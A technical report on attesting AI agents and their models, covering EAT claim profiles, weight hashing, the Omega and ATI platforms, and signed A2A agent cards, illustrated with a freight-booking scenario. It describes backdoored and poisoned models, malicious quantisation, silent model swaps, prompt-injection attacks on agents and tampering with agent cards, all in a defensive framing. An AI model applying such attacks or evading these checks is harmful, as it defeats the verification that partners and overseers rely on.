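| Which build of A is running? | Yes, if B has reference values for the four registers | Yes, with reference values | Yes, if B's Verifier has reference values | Only if the Verifier reports it |
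| How old are the measurements? | Up to an hour in the draft's example | As old as the stored Evidence | Tied to this request, but A chose the nonce | Tied to this request, but A chose the nonce |
| Has a proxy removed the attestation? | Yes, the signature would fail | Yes, the signature would fail | Only if B requires attestation from A | Only if B requires attestation from A |
| Has a proxy changed the request body? | No | No | Not with a WPT | Not with a WPT |
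| Which weights is A's hosted model using? | No | No | No | No |

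## A token vocabulary for the model behind an agent

The two drafts that send measurements with a workload's token have no claims that describe a model. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an IETF draft, defines 13 claims that an AI agent can present to another service, including a model's name, a hash of its weights and an identifier for its training data. The latest version appears to be the one from 23 February 2026, which expired on 27 August.

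### What EAT supplies

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is the IETF's standard container for attestation claims. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam et al.) defines it as either a JWT or a CBOR Web Token (CWT), the JWT's compact binary counterpart. Evidence and Attestation Results can both use this format, and a Verifier may copy claims from one into the other unchanged.

EAT already has claims for a nonce, a device's serial number and the name of its software. Its most useful feature for AI agents is `submods`, which lets one token describe a system with several parts. Each part can be a set of claims covered by the outer token's signature, or a complete token with its own signer.

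A profile is a document that narrows EAT for one use. Lundblade and colleagues call a profile full if it settles enough for a receiver to decode, verify and check the freshness of every token that follows it. Messous and colleagues allow both encodings, name no signing algorithm and offer a choice of freshness methods, so their profile is partial. EAT has a claim for naming the profile a token follows, but Lundblade and colleagues forbid using that claim for partial profiles. The manufacturer and the freight company would have to agree on the remaining details themselves.

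EAT also sets no minimum level of security. A token that an ordinary program signs on a laptop is as valid as one from a secure chip, and the receiver has to find out which kind it has. Messous and colleagues recommend tying their claims to hardware "where available", so a token whose claims are not tied to hardware would still comply with their draft.

### Measured claims and stated claims

A machine can hash a weights file, but it can't examine the weights and work out which documents the trainers used. Some of the profile's claims can therefore come from measurement, while others can only repeat what somebody stated:

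| Claim | What it describes | Can a machine measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| `ai_model_hash` | The model's weights and architecture | Yes |
| `model_arch_digest` | The model's computational graph, meaning the sequence of operations it performs | Yes |
| `input_policy_digest` | The rules on which inputs the AI agent may process | Yes, but the hash doesn't show that the AI agent follows the rules |
| `ai_sbom_ref` | A software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists libraries and their versions | It can hash the list, but that doesn't show that the list is accurate |
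| `allowed_apis` | The addresses the AI agent may call | Only if measured software enforces the list |
| `data_retention_policy` | How long the AI agent keeps data, such as "24h" | No, though an evaluator could check measured code for this |
| `ai_model_id` | The model's name | No |
| `training_data_id`, `training_geo_region`, `dp_epsilon` | The training data, where it came from and a privacy setting used in training | No, because training finished before the AI agent started |
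| `capabilities` | What the AI agent can do | No |
| `owner_id` | Who the AI agent belongs to | No |

The remaining claim, `allowed_slice_types`, lists the parts of a 5G network that an AI agent may configure, and is also a statement.

EAT separates the two kinds of claim for ordinary software. Its `measurements` claim holds what processes on the device found there, and its `manifests` claim holds descriptions from the software's maker, which the device passes on unmodified. Messous and colleagues don't separate their own claims this way, and one signature can cover both kinds. If a TEE signs a token with a `dp_epsilon` of 0.5, the signature shows that software in the TEE put that number in the token, but the software probably read it from a configuration file.

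Stated claims can still be useful if the right party signs them. The company that trained a model knows which data it used, and its signature makes it answerable for a false statement. If the freight company only downloaded the model, its signature on the same claim is worth less.

No claim describes B's system prompt. The draft's input policy covers matters such as the region where an AI agent may operate, and Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools only as possible additions. B's owners could include the prompt in the file behind `input_policy_digest`, but they would have to tell A that they had done so.

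### A token for B

B uses two models, the small one that reads scanned shipping documents on the freight company's own server and the large one that a provider hosts. If A sends B a nonce, B could reply with an EAT containing these claims, with shortened hashes:

```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Zk3f...",
  "cnf": { "jwk": (B's public key) },
  "swname": "booking-b",
  "input_policy_digest": { "alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "b81e..." },
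  "ai_sbom_ref": { "alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "77d0..." },
  "capabilities": ["shipment-booking"],
  "submods": {
    "document-reader": {
      "ai_model_id": "urn:dev:freight.example:doc-reader-v3",
      "ai_model_hash": { "alg": "SHA-256", "hash": "5e4f..." },
      "training_data_id": "shipping-scans-2025"
    },
    "planner": {
      "ai_model_id": "urn:dev:provider.example:model-v4"
    }
  }
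}
```

The token above includes a `cnf` claim, which the draft's own examples lack, because A otherwise couldn't match the token to the key B uses in the call. The SBOM reference is a hash. The draft also allows a web address, but the freight company could replace the file at that address after signing the token.

AMD's processor can't produce this token, because it signs only reports in its own fixed format. Software inside B's VM would have to write the token and sign it with its own key, then get a report that contains a hash of that key. A or its Verifier needs both the token and the report.

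Messous and colleagues describe a chain in which the hardware measures the TEE and the TEE measures the AI agent's files, so the hash of the weights comes from a trusted parent instead of the AI agent itself. However, in their diagram of a token with several signers, the AI operator, which for B is the freight company, signs the part that contains the hash. That may be acceptable if the signing key exists only inside the measured VM, but if an employee can use the key elsewhere, the company can sign any hash.

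### The hosted model has only a name

The `planner` part has no hash because the provider holds the weights. For a proprietary model behind a cloud service, Messous and colleagues recommend an `ai_model_id` that the Verifier can match against an Endorsement from the provider. (A proprietary model on B's own server doesn't need this exception, since a hash doesn't reveal the weights.)

An Endorsement is normally a statement vouching for the attesting hardware. Messous and colleagues extend the term to a provider's statement vouching for a model, but don't specify what that statement must contain. At a minimum, it would confirm that the provider has a model called `model-v4`. It might also include a hash of the weights or an evaluator's findings.

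A match between the two names doesn't show that B sends its prompts to this provider or requests this model when it handles A's order. If the measurement from B's TEE covers B's code and settings, and that code checks the provider's certificate, A can establish where B's prompts go and which model name B requests.

Nothing on B's machine can show which weights the provider then uses. The provider could serve a full-precision copy at quiet times and a cheaper, compressed one at busy times, both under the same name. It could also add its own instructions to B's prompt. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) lists "silent substitution" of a weaker model to save money among the threats to a model's users.

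EAT can do better than a name if the provider cooperates. The provider could run the model in a TEE and issue its own token, which B would put inside its own:

```
"planner": ["JWT", (a token from the provider's TEE)]
```

The inner token would contain the hash of the weights, a nonce and the public key of the server that runs the model. B's measured code would have to check that it was connected to the server with that key. Otherwise the provider could show B a token from a trustworthy machine and answer from another. Lundblade and colleagues point out that putting one signed token inside another binds the two, whereas an attacker could swap tokens that travel separately. Messous and colleagues allow parts with their own signers, so their profile could support this arrangement, but for hosted models they suggest only the name.

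Two later drafts have the model's server sign each answer. In Sharif's design, the provider publishes a key for each deployment and sends a signature and the hash of the weights with every response. This helps protect against tampering on the way to B. A dishonest provider could still swap the weights and keep sending the old hash, unless measured software controls the signing key. Sharif's deployment record has a field for hardware attestation, but recipients can check an answer without looking at that record or comparing the hash with those of known models.

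*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) puts the signer inside a TEE. After each request, the workload that ran the model signs an EAT containing hashes of the weights, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document. The recipient has to obtain that document separately, then verify it and its link to the signing key. The first version supports only AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. If B's provider issued such receipts, B could tell which weights had produced each answer. A would learn less from them, because it doesn't have the prompt B sent to the provider and so can't match the request hash to its own order. Both Sharif's and Tsyrulnikov's drafts have expired.

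### Which changes the weights hash detects

For the local model, A has a hash to compare. Messous and colleagues recommend computing it from the saved model file and not from the numbers in memory. Applied to B's document reader, that rule gives these results:

| Change | Does `ai_model_hash` change? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a single weight in the file | Yes |
| The company saves the same weights in another file format | Yes, although the weights are the same |
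| The company compresses the weights and saves a new file | Yes |
| B's software compresses the weights while loading them | No |
| The company adds an adapter in a separate file | No |
| The company merges the adapter into the weights file | Yes |
| The software that loads the model hashes one file and loads another | No |

The draft says the hash covers a "canonical serialization", meaning one agreed way to turn the model into bytes, but it doesn't specify one and mentions ONNX and PyTorch files only as examples. If an evaluator hashes the ONNX version and B loads the PyTorch version, A sees a mismatch even though the model is the same. The draft also says in one place that the hash covers "weights and architecture" and in another that it covers only weights, and it has no rule for models that come in several files.

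Sharif instead hashes the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. For large models, Sharif hashes each layer separately and combines the results into one hash with a Merkle tree. Hashing tensors could give the same result for every file format, but only if everyone used the same tensor order and number encoding, and Sharif doesn't define these either. Tsyrulnikov's format has an optional `model_hash_scheme` claim, which presumably records the method. That seems a sensible minimum, since a recipient could at least tell a different model from a different hashing method.

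**Quantisation.** Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at 16 bits each and about 4 GB at 4 bits. The two files have unrelated hashes, so A can't tell from the hashes that one file came from the other. Sharif proposes a signed record that links the two files and includes the hash of the conversion tool and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors could indicate that someone altered the weights during conversion.

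That check would miss a more careful attack. Sharif cites 2025 research in which attempts to plant malicious weights succeeded 88.7% of the time, in quantised models that passed all standard security checks. If an attacker prepares the full-precision model so that ordinary rounding brings out the harmful behaviour, the rounding errors will look normal. An evaluator therefore needs to test the quantised file that B loads and publish its hash.

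An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. The freight company could download a well-known open model, add an adapter trained on its own bookings and still truthfully report the original model's hash. It could list the adapter as another part under `submods`, but the draft doesn't require this, so A can't conclude that B uses no adapter just because none is listed.

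The program that loads B's weights must also hash the same file it loads. If it copied the expected hash from the model's download page instead, A would always see a match. Even a program that does hash the file can load different weights if the file is on a shared disk and someone replaces it between the hashing and the loading. Keeping the weights on the verified disk described earlier prevents that swap.

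The hash is therefore only as reliable as the software that computes it, so A needs a measurement of that software too. Messous and colleagues assume that the TEE's launch measurement covers the AI agent's code and configuration. It can on the freight company's own servers. On the public clouds that Pontes and colleagues tested, the AMD launch measurement alone cannot cover them, so A could not tell from it which program reported the hash.

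There is also no claim for when B computed the hash. EAT's `iat` claim records when B created the token, but Lundblade and colleagues note that some of the data in a token may be days old. A fresh nonce doesn't show how old the hash is either.

### Wrong numbers for the hash algorithms

In the binary form of the token, a number identifies the hash algorithm. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official list in IANA's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (2017), which it last updated in November 2026. Two of the three numbers in the draft are wrong:

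| Number | Algorithm in the draft | Algorithm in IANA's registry | Length of the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| -16 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | 32 bytes |
| -43 | Not mentioned | SHA-384 | 48 bytes |
| -44 | SHA-384 | SHA-512 | 64 bytes |
| -45 | SHA3-256 | SHAKE256 | 64 bytes |

The registry has no number for SHA3-256. The draft's complete example also pairs -44 with 30-byte hashes, which are too short for any algorithm in the table.

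If B followed the draft and A followed the registry, A would expect a 64-byte SHA-512 hash but receive 48 bytes. A would most likely reject a sound model. That is safer than accepting a bad one, but it would still stop the two companies from working together. The JSON token above avoids the problem by naming the algorithm in words.

The claim numbers have a different problem. Messous and colleagues ask IANA to register -75000 to -75012, but IANA's *CBOR Web Token (CWT) Claims* (2018) reserves everything below -65536 for private use. Anyone may use those numbers without registering them, so another company could give -75001 a different meaning. Tsyrulnikov also uses private numbers, but treats them as private and requires every token to name its profile, which tells the recipient how to read them. These errors are easy to correct, though they suggest that few people have tried to implement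 the format.

### The earlier capability draft

*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) had proposed EAT claims for AI agents eight months earlier. Its main claim, `agent_capabilities`, lists an agent's planning methods, language models, tools and reasoning styles, and whether it can delegate work. Another claim lists constraints, such as a limit on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Huang posted a single version of the draft in June 2025, and it expired in December.

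Nearly all of this information is stated rather than measured. `model_fingerprint` could be the exception, but Huang defines it as a "hash or identifier" of the model or its weights. One AI agent could supply a SHA-256 hash and another a product name, and both would comply.

Messous and colleagues distinguish their profile from Huang's draft by its "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims". The hashes fit that description, but the profile also has a `capabilities` claim, which is no easier to measure than the one in Huang's draft.

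Huang's draft is stronger in one respect because it includes a claim for endorsements by a registry or certifying authority. A statement about B's capabilities would be more credible if an independent tester had signed it. But the draft lets the endorser sign either the claims or only their schema, which defines their format. The example endorses only the schema, so it would show that B's claims were formatted correctly but not that they were true.

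### Who publishes the reference hashes

A can use the hash of B's document reader only if A has a reference value to compare it with. Messous and colleagues tell Verifiers to consult authoritative registries, such as a "secure model catalog", but don't name one. For an open model, anyone can download the file and compute its hash, and the publisher can sign the file. Sharif notes that the Open Source Security Foundation's Sigstore tools already sign model files, though they don't cover what a running model produces.

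A private model is harder to identify. If the freight company trained the document reader itself, only the company can supply the reference value, and A can tell whether the model has changed but not what it is. The same is true of the hosted model if its provider publishes a hash but keeps the weights secret. An independent evaluator with access to the weights could test the model and publish the hash with the results. EAT's `dloas` claim, which refers to certificates that a registrar stores, could point to such a result. Lundblade and colleagues forbid a Verifier to issue the claim unless the system has received the certification. They designed it for devices and applications, so evaluators would have to agree on how to apply it to models.

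Newer drafts also address this gap. In *PTV Attested Agent Identity*, Damodaran (2026) objects that OAuth and SPIFFE don't verify which model an AI agent runs, and gives the example of a hospital that needs proof that an approved model produced a diagnosis. The IETF's *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another internet-draft, includes a "Model Manifest attestation" that was in production use by June 2026. None of these designs, including Tsyrulnikov's, has become the common vocabulary that services from different companies would need.

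### Why a matching hash doesn't make a model safe

Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the document reader during training, so that a certain phrase in a scanned invoice makes it report the wrong consignee. The publisher, unaware of this, releases the file and signs its hash. B loads exactly that file, measured software computes the hash correctly, and A finds a match. Every check has worked, but none of them detects the backdoor. Sharif cites 2025 research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of any size.

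A hash doesn't show whether a model's weights are harmful. It also doesn't show how similar two models are, so A can't tell whether an unfamiliar hash belongs to an approved model with one harmless change or to a completely different model. Tsyrulnikov accordingly states that the receipts don't prove model correctness. In *AI Attestation Receipts*, Chueayen (2026) likewise makes no claim that a decision was correct, safe or free of model error.

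The match does let A use what other people know about B's model. If researchers find the backdoor, they can publish the file's hash, and A can refuse any AI agent that reports that hash, whatever the model is called. This works well when an honest company doesn't know about the backdoor. A company that wanted to keep using the model could change one weight to get a new hash, so A is safer accepting only hashes that an evaluator has approved. Even then, B may use different prompts and tools from those the evaluator tested.

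## Research platforms that measure agents, tools and models together

A hash of B's weights is of limited use to A unless A also knows which program computed it, which prompt B follows and which tools B can call. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the most complete attempt to cover all of these. Omega runs many AI agents and the models they use inside one confidential VM, and a layer called the Trusted Agent Platform isolates them.

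### Many AI agents in one confidential VM

Each agent could instead run in its own confidential VM, but in the group's tests such a VM took about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 of them on one machine. The VM's attestation report also describes a single image, even though different companies may have written the agent's code, trained the model and supplied an adapter.

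Omega divides one VM using privilege levels, a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP processors that restricts which memory each layer of software can reach:

- **Level 0** holds the trusted monitor, a small program that includes a virtual TPM.
- **Level 1** holds the Trusted Agent Platform, which controls storage, networking and the GPU, and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their messages.
- **Level 2** holds the agents and the server that runs their models.

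The processor stops an agent at level 2 from reading or changing anything at levels 0 and 1. The agents all share level 2, so the platform separates them from one another in software, by giving each its own address space. Agents have no network access of their own, so every call to a tool or another agent passes through the orchestrator.

AMD's attestation report doesn't cover GPU memory, so Omega uses an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, where the GPU provides its own report. Omega checks that report, then opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.

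The freight company could move B and its document reader onto Omega fairly easily. Moving B's main model would be harder, because Omega can measure only the weights it runs itself. Either the model provider would have to supply its weights to the platform, or the company would have to switch to an open model.

### What Omega hashes, and when

Bodea and colleagues call their protocol differential attestation, because Omega hashes only what is new and reuses the hashes it already has:

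| When | What Omega measures | What does the measuring |
|---|---|---|
| The VM launches | The trusted monitor | AMD's secure processor |
| The VM boots | The firmware, then the kernel and platform | The monitor, then the firmware, with the results in the virtual TPM |
| The platform connects to the GPU | The GPU's identity, firmware version and confidential mode | The GPU's own attestation |
| Someone first uses an application | The agents' code, models, adapters and built-in policy | An attestation service in the VM |
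| A request finishes | The input, the user's policy and the result | The same service |

The monitor contains the reference values for the firmware and the kernel and halts the boot if either doesn't match. Changing the approved kernel therefore changes the monitor and the launch measurement. This design requires a host that lets the customer choose what the VM runs first, but on the public clouds that Pontes and colleagues tested in 2024, the provider made that choice.

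B's prompt would be covered if it were part of B's code, as it is in the group's sample program. A prompt that B fetched later from an outside service would not be covered, but it might appear in Omega's log of B's calls.

### How A would check B

The protocol runs between Omega and a user. If A took the user's role, the exchange would go like this:

1. A sends a nonce.
2. Omega creates a key pair for a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over an open network. It then asks AMD's secure processor for a report that includes the nonce, a hash of the new public key and a hash of the GPU's report.
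3. Omega sends A both reports, the virtual TPM's measurements and the public key.
4. A checks them against its reference values and completes the key exchange. The shared secret encrypts everything that follows, and A doesn't have to repeat these four steps for later requests.
5. A sends its order with a policy and a new nonce.
6. Omega runs B, then returns the answer with a report that combines the hashes of B's code, models, adapters and policy with those of the order and the answer.
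7. A checks the nonce and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

The hash of the public key binds the report to that key, so an attacker who relays the report can't read A's order. Unlike the credentials described so far, the last report connects a specific answer to the model and code that produced it.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within a given model. The main property they proved is:

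```
If    AttD(U, r, d, c_G) at time i   and   Req(r, c_app) at time j
then  Exe(d, r, c_G, c_app) at some time k before i,
      and the attacker never learns r or d
```

`AttD` means that user U has accepted `d` as the result of request `r` from a platform with configuration `c_G`. `Req` means that the request calls for `c_app`, a particular set of code, model, data and agent policy. `Exe` means that the platform computed `d` from `r` with that set. The proof assumes that an attacker can read, change and drop any network message. It also assumes that the hardware reports are sound and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry from which it downloads code and models. The proof covers the protocol's design but not the group's implementation.

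*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says that Omega's agents include their attested identity in messages to one another so that each can verify the other. Bodea and colleagues intend an agent's identity to account for its peers, but the protocol they specify and prove includes only a user and a platform. They also don't describe a public signing key for the final report. If only a secret shared with the recipient protects the report, the recipient can rely on it but can't use it to convince anyone else, because the recipient could have written it using the same secret.

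### Limits on what B may do

Omega also lets the user attach rules to a request. For example, A could allow B to contact only one named customs broker and book only one shipment. The orchestrator enforces these rules outside B's code, and the report contains a hash of them. This gives A some control over B's behaviour, which a measurement alone can't provide.

The group tested this with five kinds of attack that planted instructions in text, such as to leak a file or buy an item twice. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and no policy, between 90% and 100% of the attacks succeeded. With a policy, none did, although the defense against one kind was to ask the user to confirm the action. The group wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the test shows that Omega enforces a good policy but doesn't measure whether users would think of one. The agent's success rate at its proper task fell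 from 99% to 71% under attack and recovered only to 81% with the policy. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a model call.

### What the group built and timed

The Omega prototype only partly demonstrates that hardware attestation applies directly to multi-agent systems, which is what Kurtz and Krawiecka cite it for. It runs on real AMD and Nvidia hardware, but it lacks the privilege levels, and the group tested it without the measured boot. An agent that broke out of its sandbox could therefore have reached the software that records the hashes.

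Averaged over 100 runs, attestation took the following times:

| Part attested | Time | When A would wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | First contact |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | First use of the model |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | First use of the application |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

Attestation would take nearly 26 seconds for A's first order and about 0.2 seconds for each later one. Over 1,000 orders that comes to just under 4 minutes, compared with about 7 hours if Omega repeated every step each time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that takes the same approach. It hashes the weights once at start-up, because a separate hardware attestation for every party, record and model call would account for most of the overhead.

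It may be possible to reduce the platform's 8.3 seconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel TDX machine together with an Nvidia H200 GPU, though with different hardware and software. However, a finished Omega would also need its measured boot. The virtual TPM that Pontes and colleagues tested slowed start-up considerably, but Omega would have such a delay once per VM, not once per agent.

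The group compared Omega's running speed with that of agents in containers, in ordinary VMs and in separate confidential VMs. The agents used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to carry out tasks on test websites, such as managing orders in a shop. Omega took 5% to 20% less time per step than separate confidential VMs, 7% more than ordinary VMs and 36% more than containers. These figures leave out the time Omega spends computing hashes.

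Most of Omega's gain comes from agents sharing a VM. A new agent started in about 0.1 seconds, 181 times faster than a confidential VM. Omega used about a tenth as much memory as separate confidential VMs, and messages between agents arrived three to seven times faster because they went through shared memory. The confidential GPU mode reduced the model's throughput by less than 3%. The group estimates that the missing privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, based on the measured time per switch between levels and the number of switches a task would need.

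### What stays outside Omega's measurement

Bodea and colleagues list "tool attestation" as their defence against poisoned tools, but their protocol doesn't hash tools, and they exclude external services from the software that users must trust. If B calls a port authority's booking system, A's policy can restrict B to the right address, but the attestation report doesn't cover the software running there.

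Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest a partial remedy, which they call speculative, for tools that run beside the agent. The operator would fix the set of tools at start-up and include it in the initial measurement, so a recipient could see that the agent had only those tools. They add that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. For example, a tool that reads files and one that sends email can together leak a company's data.

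Omega's attestation report also has no hash of an agent's saved memory, although Omega encrypts that memory and detects if the host restores an old copy. If B read a malicious document last week and saved a note about it, every hash of B's code and model would still match today. The group assumes that a component behaves as measured once Omega has accepted it, and excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

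### From Omega's report to an SVID or WIT

Omega could support both WITs and SVIDs, although it issues neither. An issuer could check Omega's reports as A does, then sign a WIT for B that includes the hashes of B's code, models and policy as extra claims. SPIRE could instead use the hashes as selectors when it issues B an SVID, in which case A would not see them.

Either way, the launch measurement would not be enough to identify B, since every AI agent in the VM shares it. The orchestrator would have to identify the requesting agent to the issuer. The platform would probably also have to hold B's private key, because B can't open connections itself. The hashes of A's order and B's answer apply to only one request, so they would have to go back to A with the answer rather than in a credential that lasts an hour.

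### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Omega requires special hardware and a new platform. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) instead puts a checking proxy in front of existing agents. It borrows the TPM's pattern of measuring components before they run, and applies it to the model, the tools and the system prompt.

Each company runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA, and partner companies exchange public keys in advance, as in SPIRE's federation. Nguyen and Husain have released an open-source package that uses the IETF's WIMSE and EAT formats. When A calls B, B's proxy receives:

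```
Identity token   A's identity, plus the approved model, tool list
                 and system-prompt hash
                 signed by the manufacturer's AgentCA

Request proof    shows that the caller holds A's private key

Report (EAT)     the model, tools and prompt A is running now
                 produced and signed on A's side, by its host
```

The proxy verifies the signatures, then compares the report with the approved values in the identity token. If an employee at the manufacturer has edited A's prompt without approval, the values differ and the proxy refuses the call, whereas SPIRE's ordinary selectors would not detect the edit.

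The reference values come with the caller, so B's company doesn't have to collect a new hash after each of A's releases. But the manufacturer supplies both those values and the report, so comparing them can show B only that A is running what its owner approved.

Someone who controls A's host can also falsify the report, as Nguyen and Husain acknowledge. They suggest TPMs or TEEs as a future remedy. A measurement like Omega's could address this weakness if software inside the TEE produced the report and held A's key.

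### What the ATI evaluation tested

Nguyen and Husain took their results from a separate simulation, not from the released package. The simulation has eight fictional universities, each with five agents, all running in one process. Nguyen and Husain used two of the universities for the attack tests. They ran 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings of each attack and three repetitions, which gives 75 trials for most attacks. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

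These are the results for the attacks that bear most on attestation:

| Attack | Stopped without attestation | Stopped with attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone edits the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 52% | 52% |

Without attestation, the figures depend on whether the model itself refuses to cooperate. A swapped model still does its job, so only attestation reveals the swap. Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% with no defences to 84% with every check on, including certificate and tool-call checks. Normal tasks succeeded 92% of the time with the checks on, compared with 91% without them.

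The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The simulation probably checks only the names of the models. It compares the running model with the approved one in 0.2 microseconds, far too little time to hash a weights file, and some of the agents used hosted models such as GPT-4o-mini, whose weights Nguyen and Husain couldn't have hashed. For tools, the simulation compares the names of the module and function, so it might miss an edit to the function's code. Only the system prompt gets a real hash, and the simulation doesn't measure the program, its container or the host.

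The simulation also didn't test the check between companies that distinguishes ATI. When one university's agent calls another's, the receiving side is supposed to verify its own agent's model, tools and prompt, not the caller's. This happens only where a request first enters the federation, not for agents further along the chain. The released package lets the recipient check the caller, but Nguyen and Husain report no attack tests of that feature.

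The reported overhead is 174 microseconds per request, of which about 151 are spent checking the caller's signature and certificate. The figure excludes network traffic, signed reports, hardware attestation and hashing the system prompt. The measured checks add almost nothing to a model call that takes seconds, but the figure is not comparable with Omega's 0.2 seconds, which covers hashing the input and output and producing a report.

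ATI's output already fits in a WIT, since the package adds its approved values to that format. An SVID would suit it less well because the simulation identifies each agent by a hash of its public key, so the identifier would change whenever SPIRE renewed the SVID with a new key. A company could avoid this by using an ordinary SPIFFE ID as the agent's name and keeping the approved values in a separate token. For another company's software to read those values, they would also need agreed names, such as the claims that Messous and colleagues propose.

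### A measurement bound to an action token

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) keeps the standard SVID and binds the TEE's measurement to a separate, short-lived OAuth token. The agent uses its SVID to show who it is, then obtains the token, which permits one class of action, such as recommending a drug dose. The binding prevents a compromised program on the host from reusing the token. This separation would suit B, whose name could stay the same while each permission depended on a recent measurement.

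In Sharma's design, the measurement describes the program that enforces the rules, not the model. The model runs on an untrusted GPU, and the TEE filters its output by removing any word or number the policy forbids before the model can choose it. A recipient could learn which filter was in place but not which weights produced the output. The filter would also allow a harmful action that satisfied its grammar.

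Sharma doesn't specify how the token would carry the measurement. An issuer could add it to a WIT as an extra claim, but the WIT would then need replacing as often as the permission. EHV renews its attestation every 60 seconds in Sharma's healthcare example.

Most of EHV remains a design. Sharma mentions a proof of concept but reports no timings, and the delay of less than a millisecond is a target. The evidence is a model check of one agent with three possible actions. It explored 324 distinct states and found no case in which a forbidden action was allowed. The check covered the policy logic but not the binding between the measurement and the token.

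## Signed agent cards and agent credentials

Before A can call B, A needs to know B's address, what B can do and how to log in. A2A, an open protocol for calls between AI agents, puts this information in an agent card, a JSON file that the freight company publishes at a standard path on B's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A can also get the card from a registry or an administrator. The header designs described earlier attest only the caller, so the card would be a convenient place for A to learn something about B before sending any order data.

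The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that AI agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare, without sharing their plans or tools.

### B's card and its signature

According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must have a name, a description, a version, capabilities, input and output formats, at least one address and a list of skills. B's card could look like this:

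```
{
  "name": "Booking agent B",
  "description": "Books freight shipments",
  "version": "2.4.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://b.freight.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book",
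    "name": "Book a shipment",
    "description": "Finds a carrier and books it",
    "tags": ["freight"]
  }]
}
```

The `version` is the freight company's own release number for B. No field describes the model.

Signing is optional. Under version 1.0 of the specification, the company signs the card as follows:

1. It removes fields that hold only default values, such as the empty `extensions` list, and leaves out any existing `signatures` field.
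2. It puts the JSON into canonical form, which sorts the fields by name and removes spaces and line breaks.
3. It writes a header with the signing algorithm, a key identifier (`kid`) and, if it wishes, the address of its public keys (`jku`).
4. It encodes the header and the card as text, joins them with a dot and signs the result.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card's `signatures` list and publishes the card.

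The canonical form of B's card is a single line, split here to fit:

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],
"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],"description":"Books freight shipments",
"name":"Booking agent B","skills":[{"description":"Finds a carrier and books it",
"id":"book","name":"Book a shipment","tags":["freight"]}],
"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0",
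"url":"https://b.freight.example/a2a"}],"version":"2.4.0"}
```

To verify the card, A gets the public key, rebuilds this line from the card it received and checks the signature against it.

Suppose someone who controls a registry changes `b.freight.example` to `b.fre1ght.example`. The line A rebuilds then has a different hash from the signed one, so the signature check fails. Reordering the fields or changing the indentation would leave the canonical line unchanged, and the check would pass. An interactive demo in an Agentic AI Foundation article lets readers tamper with a card and see its hash change. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the AG2 agent framework, warns that a tampered card could also drop a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks.

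An attacker who can change the card can avoid leaving a broken signature in it by deleting the `signatures` field. *A2A agent card*, a guide from the website-auditing company Lumar, warns that verifiers reject malformed signatures but says "unsigned cards are fine". The attacker could also sign the altered card with a new key and point `jku` to a key set on the attacker's own server. The specification lets A fetch the key from that address or use a trusted store, and its verification steps don't include checking who owns the address. A therefore needs the freight company's key, or at least the address where the company publishes it, before reading the card, and must require a signature.

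### Valid cards that fail the check

A JWT contains the exact text that its issuer signed. An agent card's signature comes without that text, so A has to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction works only if A and the freight company drop exactly the same fields. The specification describes this step in two ways. Its section on canonical form keeps every required field, along with any optional field that the publisher has set explicitly, even to a default value. Its instructions for signing and verifying just say to remove properties with default values. A programmer who reads only the instructions could reach a different result:

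| Field in the card | Detailed rule | Short instruction, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| `"extensions": []` | Remove | Remove |
| `"streaming": false` | Keep, because the company set it explicitly | Remove |
| `"description": ""`, if the company left it empty | Keep, because the field is required | Remove |

If the freight company follows the detailed rule and A's software follows the short one, A rejects a card that nobody has altered. A can't distinguish this failure from tampering.

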